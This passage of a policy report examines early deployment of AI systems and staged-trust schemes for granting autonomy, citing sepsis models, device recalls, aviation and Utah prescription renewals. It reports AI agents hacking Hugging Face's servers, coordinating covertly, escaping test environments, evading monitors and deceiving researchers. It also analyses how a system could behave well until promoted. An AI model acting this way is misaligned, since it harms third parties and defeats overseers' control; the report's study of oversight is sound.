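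Independent researchers found that this version performed poorly. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1, its results in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of the spread may come from differences in method, because the model scores each patient many times during a stay and researchers must choose which scores to count. But the wide range also fits Littlewood and Strigini's point that a program's reliability depends on where it is used.

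A hospital could have learned which end of the range it was at by running the model on its own past patients, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that health systems commonly put such tools into use without checking them internally. Knowledge about the tools at launch therefore came largely from elsewhere, and outside researchers reported the poor results.

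In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. The multicenter study tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement. But performance varied a lot between institutions, and many alerts were false, as tends to happen when a monitor looks for something uncommon.

The harm done by the first version is much harder to add up than the harm done by a wrongful debt. A doctor may recognise sepsis without the software, so a missed warning doesn't always hurt the patient. A false warning may waste a few minutes or lead to unnecessary treatment. Waiting for a better model could also have harmed patients. Studies associate each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality, so a model that worked well at one hospital might have saved lives there while researchers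 were still testing it elsewhere.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Michigan and Robodebt are notorious because they went badly wrong, so looking at a whole group of products gives a better sense of how often one fails after an early launch. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices on a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list with the agency's database of recalls. Nearly all of these devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require the manufacturer to test a device prospectively on people.

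By November 2024, 60 of the 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

That percentage alone could mislead, because a recently cleared device has had time only for an early recall. Using a method that allows for short follow-up, Lee and colleagues also estimated that 96.6% of devices would go one year without a recall, 93.5% three years and 91.8% five years. Recalls therefore do appear to be concentrated early, with about 3.4% of devices having their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

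Fixing a fault often took much longer than finding it. At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with devices that had it. For example, if 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 8% of those without it would be. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with devices from other companies. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls.

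Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing public companies to launch sooner, but say this needs further study. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more units, so more people could notice a fault. The study relied on public reports of validation and left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures. The study counted recalls rather than injured patients, so it shows how often devices needed correction but not how much harm they did.

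### How long do outside testers get?

Developers of the most capable AI models often let outside organisations test a model before release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with a cap on its use, so they could not run a large test even in the time they had.

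This evidence comes largely from testers' own accounts. Axios doesn't list how long each tester had with each model, and people who test for a living naturally want more time. But testers also have a reason not to complain. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the research organisation METR, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra fit the complaint, but one short test can't establish a trend.

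Testing can be limited by cost as well as time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder security test built on unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against foreign governments for it.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI systems can cause harm before release, while they are still being tested. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) says that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its public models carry to measure the most the models could do.

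The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May, when a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue.

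OpenAI also found that it may have trained the agents to behave this way. During one training run, agents whose tools were missing or broken learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings, and some received rewards for completing tasks in unintended ways.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but it did not immediately know whom its agents had attacked. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) pieced together the sequence from an OpenAI presentation. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

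Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that used the message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. But OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). The missed warnings came before that, so the public account of them depends mainly on OpenAI.

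Delaying release would not have helped Hugging Face, because nothing was released. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that outsiders should examine models during training, since a badly behaved model can do harm even then.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside tester mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

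### Developers that stopped

If commercial pressure always won, developers would never pause without an order from a government. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have reached its highest category of hacking ability. At the time, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it experimented on a smaller scale.

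OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found ways out, which OpenAI closed before it resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

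The outside groups METR and Redwood reported on October 22 that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

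OpenAI also cancelled a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's own explanation was milder, saying that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. In November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

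The shelving is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses are. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before customers had the model, and it gave up a launch while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. It had followed the same pattern earlier, when it withdrew a long-running model from its own staff after detecting unwanted actions through monitoring. The release of GPT-6.2 doesn't by itself show whether the model has overcome the faults of GPT-6.1.

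Anthropic suspended outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly suspended its own. It also stopped training in its riskier environments for several weeks. By August 31, both kinds of test had resumed under stricter rules. Most of the training had resumed too, but some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them or the company could install a better monitor.

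By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing training environments faster than the company could check them. In April, before any of these incidents were public, it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could complete by cheating. Automated monitors had flagged some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the alerts as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

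These halts all lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to start again. They show that developers will accept a short delay after seeing something alarming, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer would wait a year because of a risk it had not yet seen, or stay stopped while a rival moved ahead. By late August, OpenAI had also received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, Axios reports, so it could expect to bear more of the cost of another incident. By the previous section's calculation, this makes waiting more attractive even to a company that cares only about profit.

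### Cost-cutting, ignorance or weak law?

Robodebt is the clearest case in which ignorance does not explain why an operator kept using a bad system. The Australian government continued the scheme for about three years after heavy public criticism began, and officials had ignored legal advice. The scheme was a budget measure, and until a court intervened, the government gained money whenever someone paid a wrongful debt. An insurer, by contrast, bears at least a small share of the harm when it wrongly refuses a claim.

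Michigan's motive is less clear. Leaving people out of the process presumably saved on staff, but that doesn't prove that saving money was the aim. A law banning a practice does little for the people harmed by it if nobody enforces the law in time. Levin believed that federal law already prohibited what the agency was doing, yet the practice ended only after many people had lost money, and they didn't learn until 2022 that they could sue for damages.

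The early use of the sepsis alarm seems due more to ignorance, which hospitals could have reduced by testing the model on their patient records. But testing takes staff and money, and a hospital may have assumed that a product used by hundreds of others must work. The law plays a larger part with the medical devices. A manufacturer can legally skip a clinical trial if its route to market doesn't require one, and a competitor that runs the trial anyway will reach customers later.

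The problems at the AI developers had a mix of causes. OpenAI misjudged a warning it received in June, while Anthropic didn't look closely enough at its tests to get one. Anthropic was building environments too quickly for its reviewers to keep up, which suggests that speed was part of the problem. But the testers who complain of having days instead of weeks can't tell from outside whether a company is racing a rival, is badly organised, or thinks a few days are enough. These accounts are consistent with the economic models' prediction that competition will shorten testing, but they don't establish it.

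### Failures that nobody noticed

Known failures are a biased sample of early deployments. Inquiries and court judgments cover systems that went wrong, so they leave out the many that worked tolerably well from the start. The number of known failures therefore can't show what share of early deployments end badly.

The bias also runs in the other direction, because some failures never become known. A person who receives a bill for $19,910 realises at once that something is wrong, but a patient whose sepsis alarm stayed silent may never learn that the hospital had one. The best-documented cases are therefore likely to be those in which the victims could see the decision and dispute it. Anthropic went three months without noticing an intrusion, which suggests that other failures could easily escape attention.

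The device study avoids part of this problem because it started from a full list of devices. It found that 890 of the 950 had no recall, a better record than one would expect from the benefit scandals alone. Some of the 890 may still have had faults that nobody reported, and those cleared after 2022 had been in use for only a short time.

To isolate the effect of early deployment, researchers would have to compare systems launched early with similar ones launched after more testing. Lee and colleagues come closest to this, having found that unvalidated devices had higher odds of a recall. Their comparison can't separate the effect of testing from differences between companies, since a manufacturer that pays for a clinical trial may also design its devices more carefully.

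## How would trust be granted in stages?

An insurer can move its claims system from tests to deciding 5,000 claims a day in steps, granting more autonomy only when evidence from the previous step supports it. This approach is known as staged trust. The insurer has to settle in advance what evidence justifies each increase in autonomy, who can authorise it, and what would trigger a reduction.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) sets out four levels of trust for agents that work inside a company. The levels suit a claims system well, but the paper leaves open how an agent's results should move it from one level to the next, so the insurer has to write most of those rules itself.

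### The four levels

At the lowest level, *shadow*, the system drafts a decision on every claim but never acts. The human examiners decide as before, and doctors review the claims where the draft differs from the examiner's decision. If the two differ on 2% of claims, that is 100 files a day, which about four doctors can read. The doctors also need to read some files where the two agree, since software trained on the examiners' past decisions may repeat their mistakes. The system is promoted after a long run of faultless drafts on the mix of claims it will handle next. A system that does badly goes back to its developer, because there is no lower level. Shadow running is safe, but it can't show how patients and clinics will respond to the system's decisions.

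At *assist*, a doctor approves each draft before it takes effect. The insurer records how often doctors correct the drafts, and it plants known faults to see how many they catch. It promotes the system only if the correction rate is low and the doctors catch most of the planted faults. If the correction rate goes above a set limit, the system returns to shadow. This level takes a lot of doctors' time. Four doctors can approve about 100 claims a day, so the insurer would probably try it on one kind of claim at a time.

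At *autonomous-sampled*, the system acts at once and people check a random sample afterwards. Appeals and resubmitted claims start to provide evidence that wasn't available at the lower levels. The system can move up only after it has a long sampled record and enough time has passed for the slow evidence on its early decisions to arrive. A CUSUM alarm sends it back to assist. A single serious fault should too, such as refusing urgent cancer treatment without using the patient's records.

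At the *full* level, the system acts freely and auditors examine its decisions later. Larsen and Moghaddam would still require a person to approve some actions, including legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold, however good the system's record is. The insurer could lower the level after a bad audit, a cluster of successful appeals or a major software update.

Only a person can raise a level in this scheme, but a simple program may lower one after a severe decline. This makes sense for the insurer because a needless promotion can leave a patient without an operation, while a needless demotion takes up some doctors' time. Larsen and Moghaddam would keep the level in a file that AI agents can't edit. Ordinary code outside the model would check the file each time the system tried to act, so it would also stop a model that had misread its permissions.

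This scheme grants trust separately for each skill rather than to the whole agent. The same sales agent might assess new customers at full autonomy but draft contract terms only in shadow. An insurer could let its system approve routine scans by itself but keep refusals of surgery at assist. However, the code checks which skill the agent is using and not what the agent does with it, so it could let through a harmful sequence of individually permitted steps.

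### A formula for promotion

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes the rules in more detail. Its scheme also treats each skill separately, and its levels run from observing people at work, through isolated drafts and drafts that a person approves, to independent action under monitoring. It has no separate level for sampled checks.

To decide on a promotion, the operator divides the system's outputs into consecutive batches and calculates a correction rate for each, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. A skill moves up if it meets these conditions:

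1. The latest correction rate is lower than the rate three batches earlier.
2. The latest rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. If the operator has a validated automatic scorer, a set proportion of the outputs score above a threshold.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Each skill starts in observation and needs only a person's authorisation to leave it. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate rises above a separate limit or the incoming work looks too unlike what the system has handled before. To move up again, the skill has to meet all the conditions afresh, including a new authorisation.

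If a skill must improve to pass, one with no corrections in either batch fails because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A skill that isn't improving can also pass by luck. If people correct 5% of outputs on average and each batch holds 100, the latest rate will be lower than the earlier one about 43% of the time. The fixed limit is therefore the more useful condition, but it means little without a minimum batch size. Even if the reviewer misses nothing, a batch of 100 with no corrections rules out only fault rates above about 3%.

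There is no evidence yet that either scheme's rules for promotion and demotion work. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, in which one AI model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they gave the system an expert's methods and style. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. This is some evidence that an operator can detect and repair a decline in quality, but no skill gained or lost autonomy in the pilot. Both researchers also work for the company that developed the scheme, and they report no confidence intervals. Larsen and Moghaddam's position paper includes no trial. The experiment they propose would test how agents should store and read a company's information, not whether the trust levels work.

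Other schemes are vaguer about evidence. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) also describe four stages, and say that progress should depend on "demonstrated reliability, alignment, and operational safety". Their example of an agent that answers customers' emails illustrates their scheme but does not test it. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) describe three levels for medicine. Even the highest allows only limited action in clearly defined cases, under continued supervision.

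### Certificates from outside

An operator that writes its own promotion rules can also bend them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body should certify the highest level at which an agent may work. Their five levels describe what is left for the user to do:

- direct every step
- share the planning and the work with the agent
- advise the agent when it asks
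- approve consequential actions and clear obstacles
- watch, with an emergency off switch as the only control

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. To get a certificate, the developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent will not act above a given level of autonomy. An outside body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, would then run private tests. In one kind of test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a person then gives it increasing help until it succeeds often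 enough. Its level depends on the least help it needed.

A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, and changing any of them could void it. It would certify how independently the agent acts, not how well. An agent that always asks for approval could have a certificate for a low level of independence and still keep proposing bad refusals. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money for itself is about as risky as one that needs no approval. A certificate could therefore confirm to an insurer that the approval step works, but the insurer would still need its own record of faults to decide when to remove that step.

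### How many decisions does a record justify?

The four levels don't determine how many decisions a system may make each day, but the insurer can work that out from the record. Suppose doctors have checked 3,000 decisions on small claims and found no faults. If they miss nothing, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the fault rate at about 0.1%. Suppose also that each fault costs $500 and the insurer will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a day. The number of decisions it may release is

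accepted daily loss ÷ (upper bound on the fault rate × cost of a fault)

which is $1,000 ÷ (0.001 × $500), or 2,000 decisions a day. The allowance grows in proportion to the record and shrinks in proportion to the cost of a fault:

| Faultless decisions on record | Daily allowance if a fault costs $500 | Daily allowance if a fault costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
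| 7,500 | 5,000 | 125 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 500 |

At 200 checks a day, the insurer would check the first 3,000 decisions in 15 days. If the system kept a clean record, the insurer could release all 5,000 daily claims about three weeks later, provided they were all small. For faults that cost $20,000, the insurer would need a record of 300,000 checked decisions to release 5,000 a day, which would take more than four years.

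The same formula lets the insurer respond to bad results by cutting the volume, without moving the system down a whole level. If one fault turns up among the 3,000 decisions, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%, and the allowance falls from 2,000 a day to about 1,300. If the doctors catch only half of the planted faults, the allowance for a clean record halves to 1,000.

The $500 should include what a fault costs the patient. An insurer that counted only its own quarter of the harm would use $125 and release 8,000 decisions a day. The formula also limits only the average loss. If a bad update made the system get all 2,000 decisions wrong in one day, the loss would be $1 million. The insurer therefore needs a separate limit on the total loss the system can cause before anyone checks its decisions.

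### Starting small

The calculation so far treats faults as accidents that are equally likely whatever the stakes. But a system could behave well on small claims and badly on large ones, like the financial adviser who waits for a bigger sum. Economists have studied how to build trust with such a partner by raising the stakes over time.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They set the stakes together, and at any moment either can cooperate or betray the other. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, summarise the main finding of that paper and Watson's 2002 paper on the same subject as being that two good partners can always establish lasting cooperation if they start with small stakes, however unlikely it seemed at first that either was good.

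Hua and Watson's own model is closer to the insurer's position, because only one side's motives are in doubt. In each period, a manager chooses the stakes, and a worker then cooperates or betrays. Betrayal ends the relationship. A worker who gains enough from betrayal will eventually betray the manager, and the manager's schedule of stakes affects when.

Suppose that at stakes of $1,000 a worker earns $50 a month by cooperating and can take the $1,000 by betraying. The worker values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. Cooperating forever at these stakes is worth $500, which is less than the $1,000 from betraying, so this worker will betray at some point. Waiting a month brings $50 now and the chance to take next month's stakes, valued today at 90% of their size. Betraying now and waiting a month are worth the same if next month's stakes are about $1,056.

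- If the manager raises the stakes by 5% a month, the worker does best to betray immediately, while the loss is small.
- If the manager doubles the stakes every month, the worker does better to wait, and the manager learns nothing from months of good behaviour.

A more patient worker, who values next month's dollar at 94 cents, will wait for any rise above about 1.1%. Low early stakes thus expose a partner who would betray at once, but a patient one passes the same test and betrays later, when there is more to take. (At 99 cents, cooperating forever is worth $5,000, so a worker that patient has no reason to betray if the stakes stay level.)

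Raising the stakes more slowly therefore reveals more, but it also delays the benefits of trusting a good partner. In one case that Hua and Watson solve completely, the manager should start at about 30% of the maximum stakes if a third of workers are good, and at about 17% if only a fifth are. The stakes then rise gradually to the maximum.

The first stage can also be too small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had people at the University of Wisconsin play a game in which two players gain most together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Each pair played twice, and the stakes could differ between the two rounds. Players earned most when roughly a third of the total was at stake in the first round. With much less than that, almost anyone could cooperate at first without giving up much, so early cooperation was weak evidence of how a player would act later.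 Players also tended to choose this division themselves, and they cooperated more when one of them had chosen it than when the experimenters had.

As with the financial adviser, these models fit only software that can choose its present actions for their later effects, and few known faults of AI agents seem to involve such planning. Starting small helps with ordinary errors because each mistake does less harm while the record is short. But shadow running is the smallest possible start, with nothing at stake. A system that could recognise that it was running in shadow would have nothing to gain by misbehaving, so a perfect record there is poor evidence against a hidden aim that the system is waiting to pursue.

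### Caps, surprise audits and undoing mistakes

If the final level of a scheme gives the system unlimited access, a system could behave well until it reaches that level and then misbehave. Every level, including the highest, therefore needs a ceiling on the stakes. The insurer might never let the system settle a claim above $50,000 on its own, or pay out more than a set total in a day. A ceiling limits the damage a bad system can do, though it doesn't make the system any better.

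Audits should be hard to predict. If the auditors always read Monday morning's claims, a system that behaves well only on those claims will pass, whether it does so by design or because those claims happen to be simpler. If auditors check a random 10% of decisions and catch half of the faults they see, they have a 5% chance of finding any given fault. They have a 64% chance of catching at least one fault if the system commits 20, but a 95% chance of missing a single enormous one. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting repeated misconduct than a single large act. To guard against large acts, the insurer needs the ceiling and a person's approval beforehand.

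The insurer can also keep actions reversible, for example by holding payments for a day before they go out. In the worker's case, if the manager could recover more than half of what the worker took, the expected gain from betrayal would fall below the $500 from honest work, and the worker would have no reason to betray at steady stakes. The delay also gives someone time to correct ordinary mistakes. Refusals are harder to undo than payments, which is a reason to keep them at assist long after routine approvals have moved up.

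The insurer should also be able to undo a promotion. Larsen and Moghaddam leave a company's payment and accounting systems in place underneath the agents, so that a department can return a skill to shadow and go back to its old tools the same day. They propose that the first department rehearse this before a second one adopts the scheme.

### Objections

Staged trust assumes that a good record at one level is evidence about the next, which is usually harder. Of the 3,000 claims in the insurer's record, perhaps only 30 were for more than $50,000. Thirty decisions without a fault rule out only fault rates above about 10%. If a fault on such a claim costs $20,000, the formula allows the system to decide one large claim every two days. The remedy is to keep a separate record for each kind of claim and promote the system separately on each, but it may then take years to earn promotion on rare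 and difficult claims, or never earn it.

Software updates cause a similar problem, because the old version's record wasn't produced by the new one. Feng and colleagues would have the developer apply for a new certificate, with a quicker procedure for minor changes. Both of the schemes with detailed levels make the problem worse by letting the system learn while in use. Weber and Taneja feed people's corrections back to the system, which can change its outputs within hours. Larsen and Moghaddam's design uses agents' results to revise a skill's written instructions within days, but leaves the skill's trust level unchanged. The record then covers a series of slightly different systems. An insurer could freeze the instructions while it gathers a record, release changes in batches, and give each updated version a smaller daily allowance until it has passed a rerun of old claims and some new checks.

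The people who check the system may also relax as it is promoted. Suppose its true fault rate stays at 5%, but the share of faults that the doctors catch falls from 60% to 30%, so the correction rate falls from 3% to 1.5%. If the limit for promotion is 2%, the skill now meets both of Weber and Taneja's conditions on corrections, although only the doctors have changed. Automatic demotion also fails, because it relies on the same correction rate. Weber and Taneja recognise the danger and recommend periodic planted faults, but their promotion formula doesn't include the results. An operator could include them by dividing the correction rate by the share of planted faults the doctors catch. In this example, 1.5% divided by 0.3 gives the true fault rate of 5%, and the skill is not promoted. Feng and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that an agent with aims of its own might gradually lead inattentive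 users to approve riskier actions.

The hardest objection to answer is that operators under commercial pressure will promote AI systems early. Hua and Watson show that the temptation exists even without a rival. In one version of their model, the manager plans 30 periods of slowly rising stakes so that every bad worker betrays in the first. Once a worker has cooperated in that period, the manager is sure the worker is good and wants to jump to the maximum stakes. But a bad worker who expects the jump will cooperate in the first period and wait for it. A slow schedule therefore reveals bad workers only if the operator can be relied on to keep to it.

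Having a person sign off on each promotion offers little protection if that person's bonus depends on cutting costs. Larsen and Moghaddam propose to judge a rollout chiefly by its "time-to-full-autonomy", checked against how often performance declines or the company has to reverse a change, but the main measure still rewards haste. It would be safer for the insurer to write down the required evidence before the trial starts and give the decision to someone who gains nothing from speed. Outside certification might also help if the certifier doesn't depend on the developer's fees.

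Demotion also has to remain practical, so the number of claims an insurer can safely promote depends partly on how many doctors it keeps to take them back. An insurer that has moved 5,000 claims a day to full autonomy would need 208 doctors to return them all to the assist stage. If it has kept only four, they can approve about 100 claims a day, and the insurer must either let the rest wait or leave a faulty system running.

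## Where has staged trust been tried or required?

Airlines have worked under a form of staged trust since 1985, with a regulator deciding each time whether to extend it. From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying on one engine, which forced them onto indirect routes across oceans. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, for aircraft and airlines with good enough records. The rules became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations.

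The main evidence is how often engines shut down in flight. To qualify by service record, a combination of airframe and engine must build up at least 250,000 engine-hours across all the aircraft in the world that use it. It may have no more than one shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours for the 120-minute limit, and one per 50,000 for the 180-minute limit. Airlines have also had to earn approval, traditionally by flying for a year at one limit before moving to the next.

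At one shutdown per 50,000 hours, a fleet would have about five in the required 250,000, which is enough to measure. Losing both engines far from land, the disaster that the rules guard against, is much rarer, but regulators can estimate its chance from the shutdown rate. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down is about 1 in 2,500. If the aircraft then has to fly for three hours on the other engine, the chance that this engine also fails is about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives roughly one double failure in 42 million flights.

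The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines would invalidate the estimate, so the rules restrict one person from doing the same work on both during a single visit. An insurer has a similar problem if its claims system and the monitor are built on the same model, because both may make the same mistakes regardless of which staff are assigned to them.

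Regulators can also lower an aircraft's ETOPS limit. In 2018, the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 because of problems with their Rolls-Royce engines. Airlines could keep flying the aircraft, but only on routes that stayed closer to airports.

Regulators have disagreed about whether tests can replace a service record. In 1995, the FAA gave the Boeing 777 a 180-minute limit from its first day in service, after engine tests that simulated 3,000 flights and a programme of about 1,000 real ones. European regulators started it at 120 minutes. The FAA's approach made sense for a machine whose failures engineers understood well, and whose engines would do much the same thing in service as in the tests. It is harder to justify for a claims system, because wrongful refusals, unlike engine failures, may never be noticed.

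### California's driverless cars

California has let companies test self-driving cars with a safety driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own pilot and deployment stages.

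The stages resemble those of ETOPS, but the 2018 rules set no maximum crash rate or minimum mileage. To get a deployment permit, a company had to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied from the results that they were safe. It also had to show that it could cover $5 million in damages. Companies testing cars had to report collisions within ten days and file yearly counts of disengagements, the occasions when a person took over or the software gave up control. These counts are a poor basis for deciding whether a company should move to the next stage, because it can lower them by testing on easy roads or telling its drivers to step in less.

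In 2025, the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above about 1 in 17,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a car matches human drivers on reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles, about 32 times as far. The proposed minimum would catch a company that had barely tested its cars, but meeting it could not show that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

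The scheme's hardest test came in 2023. In August, the Commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, although city officials complained that the cars were obstructing emergency crews. On October 2, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over with her trapped underneath.

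The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown it video of the collision but not of the dragging, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The suspension was in effect a demotion, because Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors, which owned the company, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

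California could therefore withdraw autonomy quickly once it knew what had happened. But the company being judged supplied most of the evidence, and the regulator learned a crucial fact only through another agency.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has applied staged trust to a decision much closer to an insurer's. A patient whose prescription has run out normally needs a doctor to renew it. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for a trial and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic, a health technology company, signed the terms in October 2025, and they appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

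A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle.
2. The system matches the name and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network for prescription records.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
4. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

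The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that the original list had 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system acts first and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Of the four levels described earlier, the system starts at assist and ends at autonomous-sampled, with an extra step in between.

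Utah later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the next phase separately, after 250 reviewed prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, from heart medicines to eye drops. If these are the groups, moving the whole list to the next phase takes 2,250 reviewed prescriptions instead of 250.

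Because each drug group is counted separately, the system can't gain autonomy on blood thinners through a good record on vitamins. But even if perfect reviewers find no faults in 250 cases, that rules out only a fault rate above about 1.2%. Most of those cases may also involve a few common drugs, leaving little or no evidence about the rarer ones in the same group. Utah has dealt with part of that risk by removing two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

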